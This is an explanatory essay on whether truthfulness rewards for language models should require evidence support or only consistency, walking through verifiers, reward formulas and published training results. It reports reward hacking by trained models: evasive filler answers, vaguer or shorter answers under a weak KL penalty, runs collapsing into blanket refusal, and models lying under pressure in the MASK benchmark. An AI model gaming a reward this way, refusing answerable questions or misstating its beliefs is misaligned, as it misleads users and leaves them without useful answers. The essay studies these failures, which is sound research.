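# Should truthfulness training require support, or only consistency with the evidence?

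## How a truthfulness reward judges a claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is partly false. Developers can reduce the falsehoods by training a model with a reward. They let the model answer many questions, score each answer, and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A truthfulness reward scores an answer by comparing its claims with a corpus, a body of documents that the developer trusts, such as Wikipedia or a set of web pages.

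A support criterion rewards a claim only if the corpus supports it, while a consistency criterion penalises a claim only if the corpus contradicts it. The two criteria differ only on claims that the corpus neither supports nor contradicts. Such claims are common, and the developer has to decide what reward they should get.

Evidence often neither supports nor contradicts a claim. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a random sample against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did neither for the other 30.5%.

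### Training with a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge quantity of text, which rewards likely sentences whether or not they are true. Reward training comes afterwards. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a verifier scores each one. The training algorithm then makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same score, the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

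The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the model as it was before this training. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty is meant to protect the model's other abilities, but it also pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour when two responses earn the same reward.

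A reward score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so training can raise the score without improving the answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward-based training, calls this reward hacking, in which a model exploits an unintended shortcut in the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Asked who Leon Wildes is, their model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said details about his work were hard to find, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on accuracy and detail but told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

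A model can also avoid falsehood by abstaining, either by declining to answer or by writing "I don't know". Developers want this when the model lacks the knowledge. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful. But a model that always abstains is useless, so training has to include some incentive to answer.

### From a response to three verdicts

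A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a single verdict on the whole answer would not show which are which. The common solution is to split the answer into claims, retrieve evidence for each one, and have a verifier compare the claim with the evidence. The verifier is usually another language model, but it can be a person.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is a widely used version. It extracts only claims that evidence could in principle settle, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction, and replaces pronouns with names so that every claim can stand alone. It then uses each claim as a Google query, and the verifier reads up to ten search results.

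The verdict on a claim depends on its parts. One example given with the definitions is the claim that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California. The claim is supported if the evidence backs the founding, the year and the place. It is contradicted if the evidence conflicts with even one of these, so changing "California" to "Texas" would make the whole claim contradicted, although the founder and the year are right. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", either because some part has no evidence for or against it or because the sources disagree about it. From here on, "silent" describes these inconclusive claims, which the corpus does not settle.

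Song and colleagues asked human annotators to judge 320 claims from model responses against the evidence. They found that 55% were supported, 2.8% were contradicted, and about 42% were neither, nearly always because evidence was missing rather than conflicting. Because contradictions were so rare, the published metric combines the last two groups into one category, "unsupported". This doesn't affect a score that counts only supported claims, but it makes the labels unusable for a consistency criterion, which has to distinguish claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't address.

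Each of the three verdicts describes how a claim relates to a particular corpus, as judged by a particular verifier, not whether the claim is true or false. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) explicitly distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether the evidence at hand is enough to decide it.

The choice of verifier can greatly change how many claims are judged unsupported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the search tool Reddit Answers, ran two verifiers over the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a specialised checking model, classified 28.8% of them as unsupported, while a general language model acting as judge classified 11.0% as unsupported. Only 8.7% of the claims failed both checks. Answers about finance had the highest unsupported rate under both verifiers, so comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the absolute numbers.

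Verifiers also sometimes report too little evidence to judge a claim when the corpus contains enough. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence through a fact-checking system step by step. One test claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the sentence that refutes this, and the verifier reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a safeguard replaced it with "not enough information". When evidence was easy to find, the system's basic version labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence although the benchmark had a definite answer, and for 33 of them the verifier had been given the complete evidence.

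This kind of error matters more under a consistency criterion than under a support criterion. The Labor Day claim should have been labeled as contradicted by the evidence, but it was labeled as not addressed. The claim earns nothing with either label under a support criterion, but under a consistency criterion the error turns a penalty into a full reward.

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and mark a claim as contradicted when it isn't. In the *LLMpedia* study, a human annotator rechecked 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind. Agreement was around 88% or better on the supported and silent verdicts, but the annotator counted only 24 contradicted claims to the verifier's 33, and so rejected at least nine of the verifier's contradictions. The sample is small, but these errors matter because a consistency criterion relies entirely on contradiction verdicts.

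### One formula for both criteria

A single rule with one adjustable number covers both criteria. Let a claim earn

- 1 if the corpus supports it,
- 0 if the corpus contradicts it,
- *v* if the corpus is silent.

The support criterion sets *v* = 0 and the consistency criterion sets *v* = 1. Intermediate and negative values are also possible.

Researchers already use rules of this form. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence of a draft answer using separate weights for "entailed", "neutral" and "contradicted", the last of them strongly negative. It uses these scores to choose among candidate answers at inference time, without any training. For training, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares two existing rewards. One is based on the share of claims that the evidence supports, and the other gives full reward unless the verifier finds a contradiction anywhere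 in the response. Practical designs therefore differ in more than *v*, because some score each claim and others score the response as a whole. The formula covers only one claim at a time.

The average reward for a response is the share of its claims that the evidence supports, plus *v* times the share that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. For the GPT-5-mini articles, this is about 0.68 under the support criterion and 0.99 under the consistency criterion. From the same text, a developer would think the model had much left to learn under the support criterion but was nearly finished under the consistency criterion.

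Neither average reveals how many of the claims are true, because the verdicts do not contain that information. For that it helps to imagine a case in which someone knows the truth of every claim. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 72 are true and 28 false, and the verdicts fall like this:

| | Supported | Silent | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50 | 20 | 2 | 72 |
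| False claims | 3 | 10 | 15 | 28 |
| All claims | 53 | 30 | 17 | 100 |

The numbers are invented. The share of claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts is close to what Saeed and Razniewski measured. I made the share of contradicted claims far higher than theirs so that the arithmetic is easier to follow.

A claim passes if it receives a reward of 1. The support criterion passes only the 53 claims that the corpus supports, of which 50 (94.3%) are true and 3 are false. It rejects 22 true claims, including 20 that the corpus neither supports nor contradicts and 2 that it contradicts. The consistency criterion passes every claim that the corpus doesn't contradict, 83 in total, of which 70 (84.3%) are true and 13 are false. It rejects only 2 true claims.

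Two rates measure how well the corpus and the verifier perform in this example. The coverage rate, *s*, is the share of true claims that the verifier finds supported, here 50 out of 72, or 69%. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of false claims that it finds contradicted, here 15 out of 28, or 54%. The support criterion rejects more true claims as *s* falls, and the consistency criterion accepts more false claims as *d* falls.

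Both criteria pass the 3 supported falsehoods and reject the 2 contradicted truths, whatever the value of *v*. These errors come from mistakes in the corpus or by the verifier, so only a better corpus or verifier will reduce them.

That leaves the 30 silent claims, the only ones the two criteria treat differently. In the example, 20 are true and 10 are false, so a developer who moves from support to consistency accepts 20 more true claims and 10 more false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use, and developers of a brainstorming tool and a medical reference might reasonably decide differently. It also depends on the proportion of silent claims that are true, which nobody can determine from the verdicts. If 10 of the silent claims were true and 20 false, the verifier would return the same number of silent verdicts, but the share of true claims among those that pass the consistency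 criterion would drop from 84.3% to 72.3%.

### Truth, honesty and self-consistency

Truthfulness and honesty are different, though people often use the words as synonyms. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A person who sincerely repeats an old error is therefore honest but not truthful. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that honesty demands more than saying what one believes, but even under that stricter definition, being honest is different from being right.

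Measurements also show that models with more accurate beliefs are not always more honest. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked models about a fact in neutral terms to find out what they believed, then asked again in a situation that gave them a reason to say something else. They counted a statement that departed from the neutral answer as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (about −0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures will have aged.

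Both criteria compare claims with a corpus, not with what the model believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it a natural proposal to reward true answers and hope that an honest system results, and notes that developers can do this on matters they can observe for themselves. Claims that the corpus neither supports nor contradicts fall outside that range. For these claims, the support criterion gives no reward even when the model states something it has good grounds to believe, while the consistency criterion gives full reward even when the model makes up a detail that nobody can check.

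Evans and colleagues give two reasons for preferring truth to honesty as the standard. Outsiders have no reliable way to tell what a system believes, and a system that gains by stating a falsehood could pass an honesty test by coming to believe the falsehood.

Much of the machine-learning literature also uses "consistency" to mean a model's agreement with itself rather than with the evidence. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be self-consistent, for example by giving matching answers to paraphrased questions or rejecting whatever contradicts a statement they have accepted. A developer can often check this without any outside source of truth, which makes it attractive but also means it cannot replace a corpus. In one of their illustrations, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and adjusts its other answers to fit. Meiji was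 actually the first, so a model could be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong. Pres and colleagues also warn that training for self-consistency alone can lead to overly cautious answers that avoid contradiction by saying very little, and they recommend combining it with other rewards.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the answer key in mathematics and science training with a majority vote among the model's own answers, so that agreement was the only reward. Models with heavy mathematical pretraining still improved. A general-purpose model trained on science questions improved at first, but after about 500 training steps its performance collapsed as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement.

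## Rewards that require support

An early attempt to train a model on a support criterion relied on human raters. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers a question and backs the answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers collected about 33,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second network to predict which answer raters would prefer. They used its predictions as the reward and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Raters judged the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation.

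### From quotations to counted claims

One quotation can support a short answer, but not a biography of thirty statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split each biography into short statements of one fact each and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%, and its score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it described became more obscure. Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so they also built an automatic version with an error rate below 2%.

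FActScore doesn't measure how much an answer contains, and it excludes prompts that the model declines, so a model can raise its score by saying less. SAFE, a metric from 2024, added a measure of quantity. As Song and colleagues describe it, the developer chooses a number *K* of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that have support, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. If *K* is 20, an answer with four claims, all supported, scores 0.33, while one with fifty claims, forty of them supported, scores 0.89.

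SAFE also checked whether each claim was relevant. Song and colleagues dropped this step from VeriScore because it also threw out verifiable claims, so VeriScore gives an irrelevant claim the same credit as a relevant one. In the FActScore study, a claim that human raters marked as irrelevant counted against the answer.

Researchers soon used these scores for training as well as measurement. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) did so with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. *FLAME* (2024) describes how to make such pairs from FActScore. For each person, the researchers generated ten biographies, scored them, and compared all 45 possible pairs. They labelled the higher-scoring biography in each pair as the preferred answer and discarded ties.

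*FactAlign* (2024) used SAFE's procedure to evaluate its models, but replaced Google Search with Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82.

### A reward built on VeriScore

With DPO, the developer builds the pairs before training starts, so nothing scores the new answers the model gives during training. Chen and colleagues, whose model gave the evasive answer about Leon Wildes, wanted to score these answers. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, far too slow, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

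Their reward has three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ · log(1 + *F*) + μ · *R*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that VeriScore finds supported. The first part is close to the answer's precision. The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. The second part is a bonus for detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. *R* is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the size of the two bonuses. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

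Claims that the evidence doesn't address and claims that it contradicts both increase *T* and leave *F* unchanged. The reward therefore penalizes unsupported truths and falsehoods equally.

Take a short answer with four claims, all supported, and a long answer with fifty claims, forty of them supported. Before any relevance bonus, and with natural logarithms, they earn:

| | Short answer (4 of 4) | Long answer (40 of 50) |
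|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.961 | 1.156 |

Without a detail bonus, the short answer scores slightly higher, but a very small bonus would reverse the order. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, which is larger than the gap in either of the first two rows, so the judge's preference would decide between the answers in those rows. Even at λ = 0, the reward rises slightly with length because of the 1 in the denominator. A single supported claim on its own earns 0.5, ten earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98.

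The main published model was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. Its precision, averaged over six sets of test prompts, rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. A judge model chose its answers over the original model's 54.4% of the time. DPO on the same kind of score reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but the judge chose those answers only 37.8% of the time. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test scores, although with different underlying models, and no human checked the results.

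### What a model learns from the reward

Suppose λ = 0 and the verifier will find a new claim supported with probability *p*. Adding the claim changes the expected score from *F*/(*T* + 1) to (*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2), which is an increase only if *p* is greater than the current score, *F*/(*T* + 1). For the long answer above, a new claim must have more than a 78% chance of support to raise the expected score. The claim's truth and its usefulness to the reader affect the expected score only through *p*.

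Adding ten safe generalities would raise that answer's score from 0.784 to 0.820, while adding ten true details that no source states would lower it to 0.656. Deleting the ten unsupported claims already in the answer would raise the score most, to 0.976, whether those claims are true or false.

Chen and colleagues saw the effect of the generalities when they trained models with different parts of the reward:

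| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

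The second trained model has the best precision, but the judge rated its answers lowest. The researchers read its answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The relevance bonus countered this, though a large detail bonus brought back some of the problem.

Preference pairs can also teach a model to be brief rather than accurate, because answers with fewer false statements tend to be shorter, so the preferred answer is often the shorter one. For their DPO comparison, Chen and colleagues kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by no more than 10%.

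The loss of true details is harder to measure. In the main model, the number of unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8, but VeriScore doesn't separate false claims from those the evidence doesn't address, so the figures can't be used to tell how many of the lost claims were true. There is good reason to think some were. In the FActScore study, annotators marked the statement that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported. His own Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, but the page about *Românul* does. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The search results didn't mention this, and the researchers found nothing for or against it even after a long search of their own.

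Even a very good search is unlikely to find support for some claims. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Anyone could establish this by checking each president's occupation, but no single short passage is likely to state it. A model trained with this reward scores better by leaving such claims out.

### An independent reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five training methods. FLAME, FactAlign and the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO, score the claims in long answers. KnowRL and FAITH mainly score short answers against an answer key. The team first repeated each method in its original set-up, then used all five to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on the same 1,817 short questions, 495 biographies and 253 other fact-seeking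 prompts. They used one judge for the short answers and VeriScore for the long ones.

None of the five methods clearly beat the original model on this shared test. FAITH had significantly higher precision on biographies once the researchers removed irrelevant claims, but only because it had learned to reply with a word or two. FactGRPO made one small but significant gain, raising the relevance-filtered F1@K on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342. Its unfiltered precision barely changed, and its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common misconceptions.

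Amatya and colleagues call supported claims that are irrelevant to the prompt *filler claims*. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model answered that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers take account of climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the first part of the reward. The model came from a first run that mistakenly omitted the relevance bonus, but that bonus is at most 0.1, so it could hardly have offset such a score. In the rerun with the full reward, answers with more filler still tended to receive higher rewards.

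36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler. Removing irrelevant claims from the count lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every model that wrote long answers. These drops are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the labels that marked a claim as irrelevant.

These numbers show that the reward gives credit for filler, but they are weaker evidence that training caused the filler. Much of it was evidently there before training. FactGRPO's 36% was at the bottom of the range for methods that write long answers, which ran up to 46%. The original model, which was never trained with the reward, lost 7 points to the relevance filter on biographies and 13 on the other prompts, while FactGRPO lost 4 and 15.

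The test of FactGRPO was also limited. The rerun took 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly rose in the equally short first run, so the model had barely begun to learn what the reward favours, good or bad. In the original set-up, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with a published gain of 21.2. Amatya and colleagues themselves say the result applies to training on a tenth of the budget, not to the method itself.

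Results for the older methods were mixed. The published FactAlign model made 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones than the model it started from, but a version retrained without part of the original data got worse. FLAME again improved factuality, but by about half as much as published. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not replicate, since a judge preferred its answers to those of ordinary preference training only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original study.

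The choice of corpus mattered more than the choice of method. When the team checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points, and the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. A developer who used those articles as the corpus would train the model to drop the other three fifths, even though web sources support them.

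### When the source is wrong

A supported claim can still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the true answer was at a disadvantage, because a truthful model has nothing to quote unless some page says that Red Bull cannot make wings grow.

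In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the problem in an experiment on scoring research reports. They prepared 15 pairs of claims, each with one correct claim and one plausible but false claim, and gave both claims citations that supported them equally well. They then replaced a growing share of the correct claims with the false ones, from none to all. An existing benchmark that compares each claim with its cited page gave the same score throughout, even when every claim was false.

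Their own factuality score ignores the citations and is based on a web search for independent evidence on each claim. It fell steadily as the false claims were added. Both methods require support, but they check different sources. If the only source is whatever page the model chose to cite, one bad page is enough to earn the reward. A wider search makes that less likely, although an error that many sites repeat would still be rewarded. We can't tell from fifteen constructed pairs how often this happens in practice. A consistency criterion would reward the same falsehoods.

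### The case for requiring support

Requiring support has two main advantages. The first is that a reader can check the answer against its source, whereas an answer that only has to be consistent with the evidence need not point to one. Menick and colleagues made GopherCite quote the exact passage because a link to a whole page leaves the user to find the relevant sentence. A reader who sees the Red Bull quotation can tell at once what went wrong.

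Second, a support criterion discourages invention. The corpus will probably neither support nor contradict a made-up birthplace for an obscure person, so including one lowers the score even if the developer has no source that refutes it. This protection is strongest where the corpus is thin and contradictions are rare, but the criterion also discards the most true claims there.

The evidence on verifiers also favours requiring support. Two of the researchers in the reproduction study labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. A support criterion rewards accepted claims, so the model seldom gets credit for a claim that the evidence doesn't back. In most of the errors, the model misses credit for a claim that the evidence does back.

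A support score can also indicate when to abstain. GopherCite could be set to reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the short factual questions, more than 90% of its answers were plausible and supported, compared with 80% when it attempted them all.

### Support from a patient's file

Requiring support makes most sense where somebody must justify the answer from a fixed set of documents. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models for two such tasks, diagnosing heart conditions from intensive-care records and answering bar exam questions using legal passages.

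Their reward gives one point for correct formatting, up to one for agreement with the known answer, and up to two for grounding. To score grounding in the medical task, they pair the patient's main complaint and history with one other piece of evidence at a time, such as an imaging report. A separate model estimates the probability that this text entails the reasoning in the answer and the probability that it contradicts it. Each pairing's score is the first probability minus the second. They keep the score furthest from zero and rescale it to between 0 and 1.

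A passage that strongly supports the reasoning therefore gives a score near 1, and one that strongly contradicts it gives a score near 0. If no passage supports or contradicts the reasoning, the score is about 0.5, so this rule is softer than VeriScore's. Keeping only the most extreme score also has a drawback. If one report supports the reasoning at +0.9 and another contradicts it at −0.8, the model gets full credit for the first and no penalty for the second.

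The largest gains came from Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. The share of its diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and the share that were wrong and contradicted by the file fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. Its accuracy score for the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Much of that accuracy gain came from the known answers. A version trained without the grounding reward reached 57.5, so requiring support lowered accuracy by three points, while the average grounding score rose from 56.4 to 77.0. On the bar exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave about as many correct answers as before, but the share of those with good support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

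Some of the improvement may be specific to the verifier used in training. When Tamo and colleagues rescored the medical answers with a different model, the share of correct and supported diagnoses still rose for all five trained models, but only by 1 to 16 points. In the original scoring, Llama-3.2-3B had gained almost 30. They suggest that the gains were smaller because the second verifier lacked medical training. They also acknowledge that the reward cannot detect errors in the evidence, and that a well-cited answer may look authoritative even when its conclusion is wrong.

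## Rewards that only penalise contradiction

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) applies a consistency criterion. An answer earns 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web passages, and 0 otherwise. Chen, Asai and colleagues introduced the method in October 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their main comparison was with the VeriScore reward, which a different team, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, had built.

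### From a web search to a 0 or a 1

The team started with real requests to chatbots and kept those that call for checkable facts. For each request, they ran a Google search in advance and stored up to ten relevant pages. They threw out any request with fewer than three reliable documents.

During training, the model writes eight answers to each request. A keyword search picks eight passages of about 400 words each from the stored pages, and the verifier, an open model called Qwen3-32B, reads them alongside the complete answer, without splitting it into claims. Its instructions are to give a 0 only for a clear contradiction, such as a wrong date or name. Omissions don't count as errors, and neither does information missing from the passages, as long as nothing in them conflicts with it. The unsupported statement about Zamfir Arbore from the FActScore study would not lower the model's reward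 here.

The stored pages come from a search on the request, whereas VeriScore runs a separate search for every claim. If a biography gets the profession of the subject's brother wrong, the pages about the subject may not mention the brother, and the error goes undetected. Eight passages are also little evidence for checking thirty claims. Storing the pages in advance speeds up training but probably lowers the share of errors detected.

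### What perfect training would produce

Because of the KL penalty, we can work out exactly which model would score best. For a given prompt, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives answer *y*, *q*(*y*) the trained model's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty, whose strength is β:

*J*(*q*) = Σ *q*(*y*) · *r*(*y*) − β · Σ *q*(*y*) · log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

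Since *r*(*y*) equals β · log(exp(*r*(*y*)/β)), the two sums combine into one:

*J*(*q*) = −β · Σ *q*(*y*) · log[*q*(*y*) / (*p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β))]

The product *p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, *Z*, turns it into a probability distribution:

*b*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

The objective is then β · log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of *q* from *b*. Training cannot change the first term, and the divergence is zero if *q* equals *b* and positive otherwise, so *b* maximises the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting beliefs and the reward as the evidence.

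Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this means when the reward is always 0 or 1. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for every passing answer by the same number, exp(1/β)/*Z*, so the odds between any two passing answers don't change. If the reference model is three times as likely to give one uncontradicted answer as another, the best model is too. As β approaches zero, the failing answers disappear and the rest keep their proportions. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model, and it is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence of all the models that always pass.

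The pass rate at a given β depends on where the model starts. If the reference model passes with probability *A*, the best model passes with probability

*A* · exp(1/β) / (1 − *A* + *A* · exp(1/β))

To reach a pass rate of 90%, a developer needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time.

Chen, Asai and colleagues state as a theorem that their method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. For this reward, "error-free" can only mean that the verifier found no contradiction. An answer with an invented detail that no passage addresses therefore counts as error-free and keeps its odds relative to the other passing answers. The result doesn't depend on the consistency criterion, since a reward of 1 for answers in which every claim has support would also preserve the odds among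 those answers.

### Filtering the 100 claims

The invented example of 100 claims shows what the filter does to silent claims. Treat each claim as a complete answer, and suppose that the reference model produces each of them equally often. The consistency criterion passes 83 of them, so in the limit each passing claim's share grows by a factor of 1/0.83:

| Share of output | Reference model | Consistency filter | Support filter |
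|---|---|---|---|
| True, supported | 50% | 60.2% | 94.3% |
| True, silent | 20% | 24.1% | 0% |
| True, contradicted | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| False, supported | 3% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| False, silent | 10% | 12.0% | 0% |
| False, contradicted | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| All true claims | 72% | 84.3% | 94.3% |

Accuracy rises under the consistency filter, but false claims on which the evidence is silent also increase, from 10% to 12% of the output. Their share of all false claims grows from about a third before training to about three quarters afterwards. The reward doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones when the evidence is silent, so there are still two true claims of this kind for every false one.

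The formula applies to each prompt separately, which explains how a model can learn to abstain on the right questions. Suppose the reference model answers one question correctly 60% of the time, incorrectly 38% of the time, and with "I don't know" 2% of the time. If the evidence contradicts every wrong answer, the filtered model is right 97% of the time and abstains 3% of the time. On a harder question, suppose the shares are 1%, 97% and 2%. The filtered model then abstains two times out of three, even though "I don't know" receives no more reward than a correct answer.

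If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the wrong answers to the harder question, they all pass the filter. The filtered model is then identical to the reference model and still gives a wrong answer 97% of the time.

### Why short answers pass more often

Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with 30 claims passes about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). If the reference model wrote both lengths equally often, the filtered model would write the short one about 74% of the time, because more of the short answers pass. This is compatible with the theorem, since filtering still preserves the odds between individual passing answers.

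When a reward only penalises contradiction, adding a claim can lower the score from 1 to 0 but can never raise it, so the model has no incentive to be informative. Only the KL penalty keeps the model from saying less and less.

After training, biographies by Qwen3-8B, the main model in the experiments, contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0. But the average number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about 4 correct ones would have remained, so it must have been selective. "Correct" here means that the evidence supported the claim, so these counts can't show whether the model also dropped truths that the evidence doesn't state.

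The remaining claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0 per biography. Many of the lost ones were probably silent, because silent claims far outnumbered contradicted ones in the samples that Song and colleagues and Saeed and Razniewski checked. A perfect filter for contradictions would not have targeted them. Most likely, the model learned something cruder. It gets one score for the whole answer, which doesn't identify the claim that failed, so it may learn to leave out low-confidence details. That would remove silent falsehoods along with contradicted ones, which is better than the theory predicts, but it would also remove some truths.

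### The collapse at a low KL penalty

The strength of the KL penalty, β, was critical. With β at 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers that rarely contained an error, and a judge model rated them lower. With β at 0.003, the answers stayed informative. This experiment shows that models can cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers if the penalty is too weak, although the team's summary for general readers states that they can't.

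The formula for the best model doesn't predict this difference. At β = 0.003, exp(1/β) already has about 145 digits, so at either setting the best model would practically never fail and would be almost identical to the filtered model.

Dymetman's explanation is that a real network can't represent every probability distribution, and the filtered model may be one it can't represent. A network can easily memorise one passing answer, but it is much harder for it to spread its probability over all the passing answers in the right proportions. When it can't do that, a small β makes a slightly higher pass rate worth more than staying close to the reference model.

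He demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, each a 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it can't check the last symbol against the first. With β at 0.2, 97% of its output consisted of the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β at 0.1, it produced the sequence 0, 0, 0 97% of the time. The six other passing sequences, which make up about half of the filtered model's output, had almost vanished. Other settings of the same model come much closer to the filtered model, but training doesn't select them because they pass less often.

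A language model trained with Binary RAR is probably in a similar position. It can't always tell which of its claims the web contradicts, so it can't apply the filter exactly, but it can easily write answers that contain little to contradict. Dymetman describes the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

Other rewards that give credit for abstaining can fail in the same way. Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. Every run that used the published code's learning rate ended with the model refusing to answer. KnowRL at least rewards a correct answer more than a refusal, whereas Binary RAR gives both the same reward.

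One possible remedy is to train towards the filtered model directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) does this with a different measure of the distance between distributions, which penalises a model for neglecting correct answers. On a theorem-proving test, the method solved a wider range of problems than earlier methods at comparable precision. But a program can check a mathematical proof exactly, and it isn't clear how well the method would work with a verifier that misses errors.

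### Results against the VeriScore reward

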